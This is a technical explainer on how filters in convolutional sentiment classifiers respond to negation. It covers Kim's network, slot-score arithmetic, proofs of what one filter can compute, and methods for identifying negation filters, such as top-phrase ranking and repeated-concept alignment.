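# Negation in the filters of convolutional sentiment classifiers

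## Text convolutional networks, sentiment and negation

A convolutional text classifier is a neural network that sorts texts into categories using a few hundred learned sets of weights, called filters. Each filter scores every short run of consecutive words of a fixed length, and the network classifies the text based on each filter's highest score. In the mid-2010s such networks were a standard tool for sentiment classification, the task of deciding whether a text expresses a positive or negative opinion. They are small enough for a researcher to examine the filters one by one, and several studies report filters that respond to negation, as in "not good" or "never boring".

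These reports bear on the wider question of whether trained language classifiers contain internal parts that people can identify and understand. If a network classifies "this is not good" as negative, something in it has probably detected the "not", since "good" alone suggests a positive opinion. A single filter might detect the negation, or the detection might be spread across dozens of filters or occur in the numbers that represent the words before any filter is applied. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan reported in 2018 that they had found filters for "not good" and "not bad" by measuring conductance, the share of a prediction that passes through a given internal unit. Evaluating such a finding requires some knowledge of how negation affects an opinion and what the network calculates.

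### What negation does to an opinion

The polarity of a word, phrase or text is whether it is positive or negative. A negation cue is an expression that negates. *Negation-Instance Based Evaluation of End-to-End Negation Resolution* (2021) gives as examples the single word "not", the multi-word expression "no more" and the affix "im" in "imprecise". The scope of a cue is the part of the sentence that the cue affects. In the ConanDoyle-neg annotation scheme, the scope includes the main predicate of the negated event and its subject and other arguments, so it can cover most of a sentence.

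In the simplest case, a negation cue reverses polarity. *A Survey on the Role of Negation in Sentiment Analysis*, by Wiegand, Balahur and colleagues, gives the example of "I like this new Nokia model", a positive sentence that becomes negative when "do not" is added before "like". But a sentence that begins "Not only is this phone expensive" and goes on to further complaints is as negative as it would be without the "not". If a reviewer does not like a phone's design but adds that it has some intriguing new functions, the "not" negates "like" but leaves "intriguing" unaffected, because the second clause is outside the scope of the negation.

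A negation cue often weakens an opinion without reversing it. For example, "not brilliant" is milder than "terrible". Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, measured the size of this effect by showing people four terms at a time and asking which was the most positive and which the most negative. A term's score is the share of times people picked it as most positive minus the share of times they picked it as most negative, so scores range from −1 to 1. On average, negation lowered the scores of positive words by 0.926 and raised those of negative words by 0.791.

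Individual cases vary a good deal around the averages. Older software commonly used one of two rules for negation. One flips the sign, so that the score of "not *w*" is −score(*w*), and the other moves the score a fixed distance towards the opposite pole. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found that neither rule fits, as three of their phrases with the same cue illustrate.

| Word | Score alone | Score after "never" | Score if "never" flipped the sign |
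|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.556 | −0.542 | −0.556 |
| easy | 0.598 | −0.112 | −0.598 |
| better | 0.486 | 0.666 | −0.486 |

Flipping the sign of a word's sentiment score is almost exact for "never good". It is far too strong for "never easy" and gives the wrong sign for "never better", which people hear as praise. Shifting the score by a fixed amount doesn't work either, because "never" lowers the score of "good" by about 1.1 and raises that of "better" by about 0.2.

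*An Empirical Study on the Effect of Negation Words on Sentiment* (2014) tested the sign-flipping rule on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of film-review sentences in which annotators scored each sentence and the phrases within it. According to the survey *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), the study showed that negation cues tend to make positive words negative, at lower intensity, and to make negative words less negative without making them positive. If so, "not bad" is not simply the opposite of "not good", and a filter that responds to one need not respond to the other.

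The other difficulty is scope, or which words a negation applies to. A common shortcut treats every word from the cue to the next punctuation mark as negated. In 2002 Pang and colleagues used this shortcut in a classifier that counted words and ignored their order, so "like" after "not" became a separate artificial word, "NOT_like". As Wiegand and colleagues recount, the gain over plain word counts was negligible. Most of the artificial words appeared only once or twice in the training texts. Long reviews are also redundant. A classifier can ignore negation and still correctly classify a text that negates only one or two of its twenty opinions, so high accuracy is weak evidence that it handles negation.

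Counting pairs and triples of words works better than counting single words, because a frequent pair such as "not appealing" becomes a feature with its own weight. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, and the filters of a convolutional network score n-grams more flexibly.

### Kim's network, step by step

Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, described the one-layer design that became standard. Zhang and Wallace (2015), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks*, varied its settings one at a time to see which matter.

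The network first replaces each word with an embedding, a vector of $k$ numbers that stands for the word. Kim used $k = 300$. Writing $\mathbf{x}_i$ for the embedding of the $i$-th word and $\oplus$ for joining vectors end to end, a sentence of $n$ words becomes

$$\mathbf{x}_{1:n} = \mathbf{x}_1 \oplus \mathbf{x}_2 \oplus \dots \oplus \mathbf{x}_n .$$

A filter of width $h$ covers $h$ consecutive words at once. It consists of a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ with $hk$ entries, one for every number in the window, and a constant $b$. Its score for the window that starts at word $i$ is

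$$c_i = f(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}_{i:i+h-1} + b).$$

The dot product multiplies each number in the window by the matching weight and adds the results, so the total is a sum of slot scores, one from each word position. The function $f$ is non-linear. Kim's experiments used the rectified linear unit, $f(a) = \max(0, a)$, which turns every negative total into zero.

The filter slides along the sentence and produces $n - h + 1$ scores, which Kim calls a feature map. For "this film is not good" and a filter of width 3 there are three windows: "this film is", "film is not" and "is not good". Max-pooling then keeps only the largest score:

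$$\hat{c} = \max\{c_1, c_2, \dots, c_{n-h+1}\}.$$

Suppose the three windows score 0, 0.2 and 2.1. Pooling passes on only the 2.1, so the rest of the network doesn't receive that window's position in the sentence or the other two scores. Pooling also reduces a sentence of any length to one number per filter.

With $m$ filters the sentence has shrunk to a list $\mathbf{z} = [\hat{c}_1, \dots, \hat{c}_m]$. The output layer has a weight vector $\mathbf{u}_j$ and a constant $a_j$ for each class $j$, and it converts the weighted sums into probabilities with the softmax function:

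$$p_j = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{u}_j \cdot \mathbf{z} + a_j)}{\sum_l \exp(\mathbf{u}_l \cdot \mathbf{z} + a_l)} .$$

With two classes, positive and negative, the outcome depends on the difference between the two weighted sums. Pooled scores are never below zero, so each filter can push the outcome in only one direction, by an amount proportional to its score.

Kim's standard network has 100 filters of each of the widths 3, 4 and 5. The 300 filters have 360,000 weights between them, and the output layer has only 600. Training adjusts all of these weights together until the predicted labels match the labels in the data, and nobody assigns a filter its task. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018) summarises the common view that each filter becomes a detector for one family of closely related n-grams, and disputes part of it. The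 equations don't guarantee that filters specialise this way, so the view is a claim about what training tends to produce.

Kim's use of dropout during training makes it harder to find a single negation filter. Dropout sets a random half of the pooled scores to zero at each training step, so the output layer must learn to classify sentences from the remaining half. This favours networks in which several filters carry the same information. Switching off one filter in such a network may have little effect on its classifications, even if that filter responds to negation.

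Filter width also limits the scope of negation a filter can capture. Wiegand and colleagues quote the sentence "No politically prudent Israeli could support either of them", where the cue "No" is in the subject and negates the verb "support". The span from "No" to "support" is six words, one more than Kim's widest filter covers.

### Data and accuracy

Much of the work on negation filters uses film reviews. SST contains 11,855 sentences labelled on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Its two-class version, SST-2, leaves out the neutral sentences and keeps 9,613. MR, which Pang and Lee published in 2005, contains about 10,700 one-sentence film reviews, half of them positive. SST extends MR with new labels, so a result that holds on both is weaker evidence than it seems. Jacovi and colleagues also used two larger datasets, Elec and Yelp Review Polarity. Elec has 200,000 training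 and 25,000 test reviews of electronic products from Amazon, and Yelp Review Polarity has 560,000 training and 38,000 test reviews of businesses.

Kim's network classified 87.2% of the SST-2 test sentences correctly when training also adjusted the embeddings. A version with two copies of the embeddings, one frozen and one adjustable, reached 88.1%, compared with 87.8% for the best earlier result in Kim's comparison. Practitioners now fine-tune Transformer encoders, networks that relate every word of a text to every other, or prompt large language models. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compares these two options. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) lists 96.0% on the SST-2 development sentences for the encoder ModernBERT-base.

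Kim trained on both the full sentences and the labelled phrases of SST. Zhang and Wallace trained the same design on sentences alone and averaged 85.5% over repeated cross-validation. The two test procedures differ, so the gap between the results only roughly indicates how much the phrases add. The phrases could matter more for negation than the gap suggests, because a short negated expression can have its own label, while a full sentence has one label for everything in it.

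Zhang and Wallace also varied the filter width. On MR, networks with one-word filters averaged 77.9% accuracy, compared with 80.5% for width 3 and 81.7% for width 7, the best single width. A one-word filter cannot respond to "not good" as a unit. The gap of 3.8 points between widths 1 and 7 is therefore the most that combinations of neighbouring words, including negations, contribute to accuracy on MR.

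### The embedding of "n't"

A filter operates on word embeddings, not on the words themselves, and this affects which cues it can recognise. Kim initialised the embeddings with word2vec vectors trained on 100 billion words of Google News. Methods like word2vec place words close together when they occur in similar contexts. This is useful for many purposes but awkward for sentiment, because opposites also occur in similar contexts. In the original vectors, the nearest neighbour of "bad" is "good".

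Kim compared the frozen and adjusted copies of the embeddings in the two-copy network after training on SST-2 by listing the four nearest neighbours of several words in each.

| Word | Neighbours before fine-tuning | Neighbours after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| bad | good, terrible, horrible, lousy | terrible, horrible, lousy, stupid |
| good | great, bad, terrific, decent | nice, decent, solid, terrific |
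| n't | os, ca, ireland, wo | not, never, nothing, neither |

The token "n't" comes from splitting words like "isn't" into "is" and "n't". Two of its original neighbours, "ca" and "wo", are the other halves of "can't" and "won't". The other two, "os" and "ireland", have no obvious connection to it. After fine-tuning, all four of its neighbours are negation cues. The training data had sentiment labels but no list of cues, so the grouping must have arisen because these words change the sentiment of the surrounding text in similar ways.

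The consequence for filters follows from the dot product. Let $\mathbf{v}$ be the part of a filter's weights that applies to one word position. For two words with embeddings $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{x}'$, the scores at that position differ by at most

$$|\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{x}'| \le \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}' \rVert .$$

Words with nearly identical embeddings therefore get nearly identical scores, whatever the filter has learned. With the original vectors, a filter that scores "good" highly tends to score "bad" highly as well, so it cannot easily separate "not good" from "not bad". A filter that responds to "not" is also not especially likely to respond to "n't". Once the negation cues have similar embeddings, a filter that responds to one also responds to the others, including cues that are rare in the training data.

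Even without fine-tuned embeddings, a filter with 300 weights per position can give high scores to two cues whose embeddings lie far apart, but the network then has to learn each cue from its own examples. Kim's results suggest that fine-tuning makes little practical difference on the two-class task. On SST-2, a network with frozen embeddings reached 86.8%, 0.4 points below the version with fine-tuned ones. The difference was 2.5 points on the five-step scale, where a classifier must also tell a weakened opinion from a reversed one.

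The neighbour lists describe only the embeddings, so they do not show whether any filter uses the grouping. However, they complicate the idea of a negation filter. If a filter in a fine-tuned network responds similarly to "not", "never" and "n't", the embeddings may be part of the reason. The same filter weights applied to the original vectors might respond only to "not".

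## What a single filter can and cannot compute about negation

A filter adds up one number for each word in its window and outputs zero if the total is too low. It can therefore detect "not good", or detect "good" only when no "not" comes directly before it. Reversing polarity takes several filters. These limits follow from the equations of Kim's network, so they hold for any training data. What a filter actually computes within these limits depends on training.

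### The score as a sum

Jacovi and colleagues divide a filter's weight vector into one piece per word position and call each position a slot. Let $\mathbf{v}_j$ be the piece for slot $j$ and $\mathbf{x}_w$ the embedding of the word $w$. The slot score of $w$ in slot $j$ is

$$s_j(w) = \mathbf{v}_j \cdot \mathbf{x}_w .$$

A dot product of two long vectors equals the sum of the dot products of their pieces. For the window $w_1, \dots, w_h$, the filter's total is therefore

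$$s_1(w_1) + s_2(w_2) + \dots + s_h(w_h) + b .$$

The slot score depends on the word and the slot but not on the other words in the window, so "good" in slot 2 adds the same amount after "not" as after "very". The same holds in Kim's network with two copies of the embeddings, which applies each filter to both copies and adds the results.

The constant $b$ is the same for every window, so it doesn't affect which window scores highest, which is why Jacovi and colleagues ignore it. But it does affect whether the filter "fires" (has an output above zero), because that happens only if the slot scores add up to more than the threshold $\theta = -b$. If the threshold is higher than any single word's slot score, the filter fires only for combinations of words.

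In a trained network, a filter's score may have to be well above zero before it helps the classification. For each filter, Jacovi and colleagues looked for the lowest cut-off above which the network's prediction agreed at least 75% of the time with the class that the filter favours. On the MR film reviews, setting every pooled score below its filter's cut-off to zero removed about 44% of the scores and slightly raised accuracy. A filter that scores "not good" just above zero may therefore contribute nothing useful to the classification.

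### A worked example with two filters

Consider two invented filters of width 2. All slot scores that the table leaves out are zero.

| Filter | "not" in slot 1 | "good" in slot 2 | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | −3 |
| B | −3 | 2 | 0 |

Filter A detects "not good". Each word adds 2 and the threshold is 3, so the filter activates only when both are present. Filter B detects "good" unless "not" comes directly before it, because "not" subtracts more than "good" adds.

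| Phrase | Total for A | Output of A | Total for B | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not good | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 | 1 | −3 + 2 = −1 | 0 |
| very good | 0 + 2 − 3 = −1 | 0 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 |
| not bad | 2 + 0 − 3 = −1 | 0 | −3 + 0 = −3 | 0 |
| not very good | −1 and −1 | 0 | −3 and 2 | 2 |

The last phrase has two windows, "not very" and "very good". The window that contains "good" does not contain "not", so B scores it 2, and max-pooling keeps the 2. B therefore fires wrongly, and A misses the negation for the same reason. If these were the only filters, the network would classify "not very good" the same way as "very good".

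*Semi-supervised Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization via Region Embedding* (Johnson and Zhang, 2015) describes a filter like B, with positive weights on the three words of "easy to use" and a negative weight on "not". It also proves that a single filter can detect any pattern in which each slot either requires a word from a given group or excludes all the words in a given group. The filter gives each required word a weight of 1 and each excluded word a weight of −1, and its constant is 1 minus the number of slots that require a word.

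By this construction, one filter can detect any of "not", "never" or "n't" followed by any of "good", "funny" or "great". The proof assumes that every word has its own weight in every slot. A filter applied to embeddings is more constrained, because words with similar embeddings get similar slot scores.

### Why one filter cannot reverse polarity

Filter A detects only one kind of negative phrase. No single filter can handle polarity reversal by itself on a two-word window, because no choice of weights makes it fire for both "not good" and "very bad" and stay at zero for both "not bad" and "very good".

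Suppose some filter did. The two phrases that must make it fire require

$$s_1(\text{not}) + s_2(\text{good}) > \theta, \qquad s_1(\text{very}) + s_2(\text{bad}) > \theta,$$

and the two that must not make it fire require

$$s_1(\text{not}) + s_2(\text{bad}) \le \theta, \qquad s_1(\text{very}) + s_2(\text{good}) \le \theta .$$

Adding the first pair of inequalities shows that the four slot scores sum to more than $2\theta$, but adding the second pair shows that they sum to at most $2\theta$. This is a contradiction, so the filter does not exist.

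The proof holds for any embeddings and any value of $\theta$, so more training data or a higher threshold would not change the result. The same argument rules out a single filter for both "not bad" and "very good". The task is a case of "exclusive or", a standard example of a function that no single weighted sum with a threshold can compute.

Replacing "very" with "not" changes a filter's total by $s_1(\text{not}) - s_1(\text{very})$, whatever the next word is. So if a filter scores "very good" above "very bad", its total for "not good" must also be higher than its total for "not bad". The threshold can remove this difference by turning both totals into zero, but it cannot reverse it. People's judgements are less uniform. In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's ratings, "never" lowered the score of "good" but raised that of "better".

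Two filters are enough to classify the four phrases correctly. Let filter C be a copy of B with "bad" in place of "good", so that it detects "bad" unless "not" comes directly before it. A fires for "not good" and C for "very bad", and neither fires for "not bad" or "very good". An output layer that treats a response from either filter as evidence for the negative class therefore gets all four right. More generally, Johnson and Zhang prove that $q$ filters are enough to detect any of $q$ patterns of the kind described above.

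They also show that a layer with one filter for every possible n-gram can represent any function of a window. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words and two-word windows, this would take 900 million filters. Kim's network has 300, so it cannot give each negated phrase its own filter and must use each filter for many phrases.

A filter can avoid this problem by multiplying the words' scores instead of adding them, as the network in *Molding CNNs for text* does. In that paper, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2015) argue that n-grams are useful because their words interact, and that a sum over slots misses these interactions. Suppose the slot scores are −1 for "not", 1 for "very", −1 for "good" and 1 for "bad". The products are then 1 for "not good" and "very bad" and −1 for "not bad" and "very good", a separation that no sum can produce.

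When trained on the full sentences of SST alone, their network reached 50.6% accuracy on the five-step scale, compared with 47.2% for a version with ordinary filters. On the two-class task the figures were 87.0% and 86.2%. The multiplying network could also skip over words, so multiplication alone may not explain the difference.

### Width and the distance to the cue

A wider filter can correct the error on "not very good". For example, a filter of width 3 could give "not" a score of 2 in both slot 1 and slot 2, give "good" a score of 5 in slot 3, and have a constant of −6. If "is" and "very" score zero, the total is 1 for both "is not good" and "not very good", and −1 for "is very good".

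Trained filters can similarly ignore a middle word. In *Effective Use of Word Order for Text Categorization with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Johnson and Zhang (2014) trained a network with 1,000 filters of width 3 on Amazon reviews of electronic products. Test phrases that counted towards a positive prediction included "am entirely satisfied" and "am exceptionally pleased", although neither the phrases nor the word pairs in them appeared in the training data. Johnson and Zhang conclude that the network had learned the pattern "am X satisfied", where X is any word that is not negative. Slot scores allow a filter to score a new combination of words that appeared separately in the training data.

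But each filter spans a fixed number of words. Lei and colleagues point out that "not good", "not so good" and "not nearly as good" express similar opinions with different gaps between the key words. To cover all three, a filter needs a width of at least 4. A wide filter may also respond to a "not" whose scope excludes "good". For example, a filter that detects "not" anywhere in the three words before "good" also fires for "not long but good". A negative score for "but" in the slot before "good" would prevent this, but it would also lower the filter's output for every other phrase with "but" in that slot.

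*SoPa* (Schwartz, Thomson and Smith, 2018) proves that a one-layer convolutional network with max-pooling is equivalent to a set of simple pattern matchers that accept only phrases of a fixed length. It also introduces a more flexible version, in which a pattern can absorb extra words or skip one of its own positions, so a single pattern can match "not" and "good" with a varying number of words between them.

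The evidence on whether this flexibility helps is mixed. A variant of Schwartz and colleagues' model had an accuracy of 84.8% on SST with the two options and 85.0% without them. Lei and colleagues found that limiting their network to consecutive words consistently lowered its accuracy on the five-step scale. Neither comparison isolates negation. If only a few test sentences depend on a distant "not", a large improvement on those sentences would barely change overall accuracy.

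### What max-pooling discards

Max-pooling discards the position of the highest-scoring window. It also discards how often the filter fired and in what order, as *A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences* (Kalchbrenner, Grefenstette and Blunsom, 2014) points out. A review that contains "not good" five times gives filter A the same pooled score as a review that contains it once.

The loss of order matters when a sentence contains both a negated and a plain opinion. Compare "It was good at first but not good later" with "It was not good at first but good later". In each sentence A has a pooled score of 1 and B a pooled score of 2, so these two filters cannot distinguish a disappointed reviewer from a satisfied one. Another filter that detects "but good" might distinguish them. Kalchbrenner and colleagues instead keep the $k$ highest scores of each filter in their original order.

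Pooling also limits how far a "not" can suppress a filter. B's total for "not good" is −1, which becomes zero, so B's output is the same whether "good" is negated or absent. Because pooling keeps the highest score, a single plain "good" anywhere in the text makes B fire, no matter how often "not good" also appears.

The output layer can sometimes compensate for such errors. Suppose another filter detects "not very", and the output layer counts it strongly towards the negative class. This can outweigh B's mistaken response to "not very good", but it can also outweigh B's correct response to "not very long but good". The pooled scores show that the text contains both "not very" and a "good" without "not" directly before it, but not whether the "not" applies to that "good".

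### Networks with only one-word filters

In a network whose filters all have width 1, each window is a single word, so a filter's pooled score is the highest score that any word in the text receives. This score depends only on which words occur. "Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" contain the same words, so every filter has the same pooled score for both, and the network's output is the same.

*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) shows that max-pooling in graph neural networks treats a collection with repeated items as a set. *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) illustrates the loss of word order with two sentences made of the same words, one calling something "not good" and "quite bad", the other "not bad" and "quite good". The primer uses them to criticise networks that sum word embeddings, but one-word filters with max-pooling cannot tell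 them apart either.

A width-1 network can still combine words, because taking a maximum is not additive, so the effect of one word can depend on which others are present. Suppose one filter gives a score of 1 to both "not" and "good", another gives 1 only to "good", and a third gives 1 only to "not". If the output layer doubles the pooled score of the shared filter and subtracts the other two, either word alone adds 1 to the output, but the two together add 0.

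| Phrase | "not" or "good" | "good" | "not" | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very good | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 − 1 − 0 = 1 |
| not good | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 |
| not bad | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 − 0 − 1 = 1 |
| very bad | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 − 0 = 0 |

If the output layer treats sums above 0.5 as positive, it classifies all four phrases correctly. The three one-word filters together reverse polarity, which no single two-word filter can do. They still cannot distinguish "good, not bad" from "bad, not good", because both sum to 0.

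*The Theoretical Expressiveness of Maxpooling* (2022) proves more generally that no weighted sum of maxima over smaller groups, plus a constant, can reproduce the maximum of a whole list of numbers. A pooled score is therefore not a sum of separate contributions from single words or pairs. *Representation Learning with Multisets* (2019) reports that networks with max-pooling can approximate functions of a set when a further learned function processes the pooled scores. Kim's network applies only a weighted sum and a softmax to the pooled scores, so it is more limited.

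Zhang and Wallace found a 3.8-point gap between filter widths 1 and 7. Because a width-1 network can already use some combinations of words, the gap reflects what wider windows add and may understate how much combining words contributes overall.

### Three roles to look for

These calculations suggest three roles for a filter in negation. It might detect a negated phrase, as A does. It might detect an opinion word unless a cue suppresses it, as B does. It might instead respond to the cue alone, whatever comes next. The three roles produce different outputs for the same phrases.

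| Role | not good | not bad | very good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects "not good" | high | zero | zero |
| Detects "good" unless "not" precedes it | zero | zero | high |
| Detects "not" | high | high | zero |

A filter that responds to "not good" may be detecting the whole phrase or only the cue "not", and telling which requires checking its response to "not bad". The difference matters for classification because each filter can push the outcome in only one direction. If a filter for "not" pushes towards the negative class, it helps the classifier with "not good" but pushes "not bad" towards the wrong class. Kalchbrenner and colleagues report a filter of this kind, which responds to "not" and similar words.

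A filter that a negation cue suppresses is easier to overlook because its highest-scoring phrases are ones like "very good", which make it look like an ordinary filter for positive words. Its connection with negation appears only when someone adds a "not" or reads the slot scores. Jacovi and colleagues found strongly negative slot scores for "not" in a trained filter, so training can produce such a filter.

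Real filters may also combine these roles. If filter A had a constant of −1 instead of −3, it would score 1 for "not bad", 1 for "very good" and 3 for "not good". It would respond most strongly to the negated phrase but also to each word separately. The width-1 example classifies "not good" correctly without any filter that detects the phrase. Failing to find such a filter in a network therefore would not show that the network ignores negation.

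## Filters identified by the phrases that activate them most

The oldest way to find out what a filter responds to is to run a collection of texts through the network, sort the phrases by the filter's output and read the top of the list. If the top phrases all contain "not", the filter looks like a negation filter. The method doesn't require knowing the weights, and it works for any single component of a network whose activation a researcher can record. Its results are easy to over-interpret because the top phrases are a tiny part of what the component responds to.

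### The "not" detector of 2014

Kalchbrenner and colleagues applied this method to a network they had trained on the two-class version of SST, where it classified 86.8% of the test sentences correctly. Its first layer has 288 detectors, each reading seven words at a time. For each detector, they ranked all the seven-word phrases in the 2,693 validation and test sentences, and they published the top five phrases for four detectors. One list consists of praise and another of criticism. In the third, every phrase contains "too", as in "feels too formulaic and too familiar to", and the fourth list is for "not".

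| Top phrases of the "not" detector | Position of the cues | Opinion expressed |
|---|---|---|
| n't have any huge laughs in its | 1 | negative |
| no movement , no , not much | 1, 4, 6 | negative |
| n't stop me from enjoying much of | 1 | positive |
| not that kung pow is n't funny | 1, 6 | mildly positive |
| not a moment that is not false | 1, 6 | negative |

Every phrase begins with a negation cue, but the phrases express different opinions. A reviewer who writes that something "didn't stop me from enjoying much of" a film is praising it. The detector therefore seems to respond to the cue and not the resulting polarity. To classify these phrases correctly, the later layers have to combine the detector's output with information about the other words.

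The detector is also a much simpler object than a filter in Kim's network, which weights every number in a word's embedding. In the 2014 network an embedding has 48 numbers, and each detector reads only one of them. Six detectors read each number, which gives the total of 288. If a detector reads number $r$ and has the weights $m_1, \dots, m_7$, its total for a window, apart from the constant, is

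$$m_1 x_{w_1,r} + m_2 x_{w_2,r} + \dots + m_7 x_{w_7,r},$$

where $x_{w,r}$ is the $r$-th number in the embedding of the word $w$.

The slot score of $w$ in slot $j$ is thus $m_j x_{w,r}$. Each slot with a non-zero weight ranks the vocabulary by $x_{w,r}$, in reverse order if the weight is negative. If "good" and "bad" have the same value of $x_{w,r}$, the detector gives "not good" and "not bad" the same score, whatever its weights are.

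"Not", "no" and "n't" all appear in the first slot, so training has probably given them similar, extreme values in the embedding dimension that this detector uses. If so, part of the specialisation is in the embeddings, which started out random and changed during training. The other five detectors that use the same dimension would probably be sensitive to negation cues too.

Large weights of the same sign in slots 1 and 6 would explain where the cues occur in the table. They would also make the detector add up cues that cancel each other in meaning. "Not a moment that is not false" means that every moment is false, but the second "not" would raise the activation further. These weights are a guess from five phrases, since Kalchbrenner and colleagues do not report the actual values.

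Before pooling, the network adds the detectors' outputs in pairs, a step that Kalchbrenner and colleagues call folding, so the next layer receives the "not" detector's output only as part of a sum. The other detector in the pair is applied to a different dimension of the embedding and may respond to something unrelated to negation. Kalchbrenner and colleagues also mention detectors for "all", "or" and "as...as", but do not say how many of the 288 have a recognisable pattern.

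### Repeating a phrase to fill a sentence

Someone who reads a list of phrases to identify a filter has to choose its label. In *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, Na, Choe and colleagues (2019) replaced this judgement with a calculation. They studied two kinds of deep convolutional network that read text character by character. VDCNN is a classifier with layers of 64, 128, 256 and 512 units, which they trained separately on news articles, encyclopedia entries and Yelp reviews. ByteNet is a translation network with 15 layers of 1,024 units.

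They measure a unit's activation on a sentence by its average over all positions, not its maximum. For each unit, they collect the 10 training sentences with the highest average and break them into candidate "concepts", which are single words, phrases that a grammatical parser finds, and word parts. For example, "John hit the balls" yields the phrases "the balls" and "hit the balls" and the word parts "ball" and "s".

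They then repeat each candidate until it is as long as an average training sentence, as in "the ball the ball the ball", and run the result through the network. The degree of alignment between unit $u$ and candidate $c$ is the unit's average activation $a_u$ on the repeated text $r_c$:

$$\mathrm{DoA}_{u,c} = a_u(r_c).$$

The candidates with the highest values, usually three, become the unit's label. To check the labels, Na and colleagues calculate each unit's selectivity,

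$$\mathrm{Sel}_u = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\max_s a_u(s) - \min_s a_u(s)}.$$

Here $\mu_-$ is the average activation on training sentences that contain none of the unit's concepts, and the denominator is the range of the unit's activations over the training set. They calculate $\mu_+$ in several ways, including from the repeated text and from ordinary training sentences that contain a concept. Suppose a unit's activations range from 0 to 10 and average 2 on sentences without "not". If repeated "not" gives an activation of 7, the selectivity is 0.5. If ordinary sentences with "not" average only 3, the selectivity is 0.1.

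In all the networks, selectivity was highest for the repeated text, lower for ordinary sentences that contain a concept, and lowest for random sentences. Na and colleagues chose the concepts for their high activation on the repeated text, which partly explains its high selectivity, so the ordinary sentences provide better evidence.

The clearest case involving negation is unit 711, which the method aligned with "should", "would", "not" and "can". Its top sentences include "That would not be democratic" and "Europe cannot and must not tolerate this". No VDCNN layer has more than 512 units, so unit 711 must belong to a translation network and has no role in sentiment classification. The sentences also read like debates in the European Parliament. In all five sentences that Na and colleagues print, "not" occurs with a modal verb or another auxiliary, so the unit may respond to a grammatical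 group of words that stand before the main verb.

In discussing the sentiment network trained on Yelp, Na and colleagues name the concepts "worst", "2 stars" and "awful", but no negation unit. They describe unit 244 in the last VDCNN layer, whose concepts include "very disappointing" and "absolute worst place". Each of its concepts occurs only once in its top 10 sentences, so the unit seems to respond to a negative tone in general. Such a unit could respond to "not good" without responding specifically to "not".

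### What repeated text leaves out

A unit's response to unnatural text such as "not not not not" can differ from its role in ordinary sentences. The table illustrates this with the invented two-word filters of the previous section. Filter A detects "not good", and filter B detects "good" unless "not" comes directly before it. The table also includes the version of A with the constant −1 and a simple cue filter that gives "not" a score of 2 in slot 1. Each entry is the average output over a long repeated text.

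| Filter | "not" repeated | "good" repeated | "is not good" repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A with constant −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cue filter | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |

The method labels A and the cue filter correctly. It labels B "good" but does not show that "not" suppresses the filter. All three texts tie for the third filter, although "not good" produces an output of 3 in a single window and neither word alone produces more than 1. A repeated word has an advantage because it is in the right slot in every window, while only one window in three contains "not good".

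Na and colleagues chose repetition because the alternatives they tried had the opposite bias. Deleting a candidate from the top sentences and measuring how far the activation fell favoured long phrases, since deleting "hit the ball" also deletes "hit". Running a single copy of each candidate also favoured long phrases. A measure based on how often a candidate occurs in the top sentences favoured phrases that are rare in the training data.

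They also report that more than 90% of units in every layer are interpretable, meaning that some repeated concept activates the unit at least as strongly as its top training sentences do. This standard is easier to meet than it sounds. Consider a unit that gives each word $w$ a separate score $s(w)$ and averages the scores. For any sentence of $n$ words,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(w_i) \le \max_i s(w_i).$$

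The right-hand side is the unit's activation on an input that repeats the sentence's highest-scoring word. Such a unit therefore passes even if its weights are random. The units in VDCNN and ByteNet combine characters over several layers, so the inequality need not hold for them. Interpreting the 90% would still require a comparison with untrained networks.

A label also doesn't show that the network uses the concept. In the last layer of the news classifier, the number of units aligned with a concept correlated more strongly with the concept's frequency in the training data (0.73) than with its effect on the network's errors (0.49). Units may therefore align with a word such as "not" partly because it is common.

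### Patterns in random directions

Top-ranked sentences can share a pattern even when the unit has no special meaning. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this for BERT, a widely used Transformer encoder, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ranked sentences from four collections by how strongly they activated single neurons in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from novels described people taking out objects such as a business card. Each list suggests a clear but different meaning for the neuron.

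They then showed annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them whether the sentences were top-ranked or chosen at random. Some of the top-ranked sets came from individual neurons and others from random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of all 768 neurons.

| Origin of the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
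| Top-ranked for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of the embeddings. Similar sentences lie close together, so the far end of almost any direction contains a cluster of similar sentences. Each collection also covers only a narrow range of language, so the clusters change from one collection to the next. Annotators contributed as well, since some found patterns far more readily than others. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing a proposed meaning on several collections.

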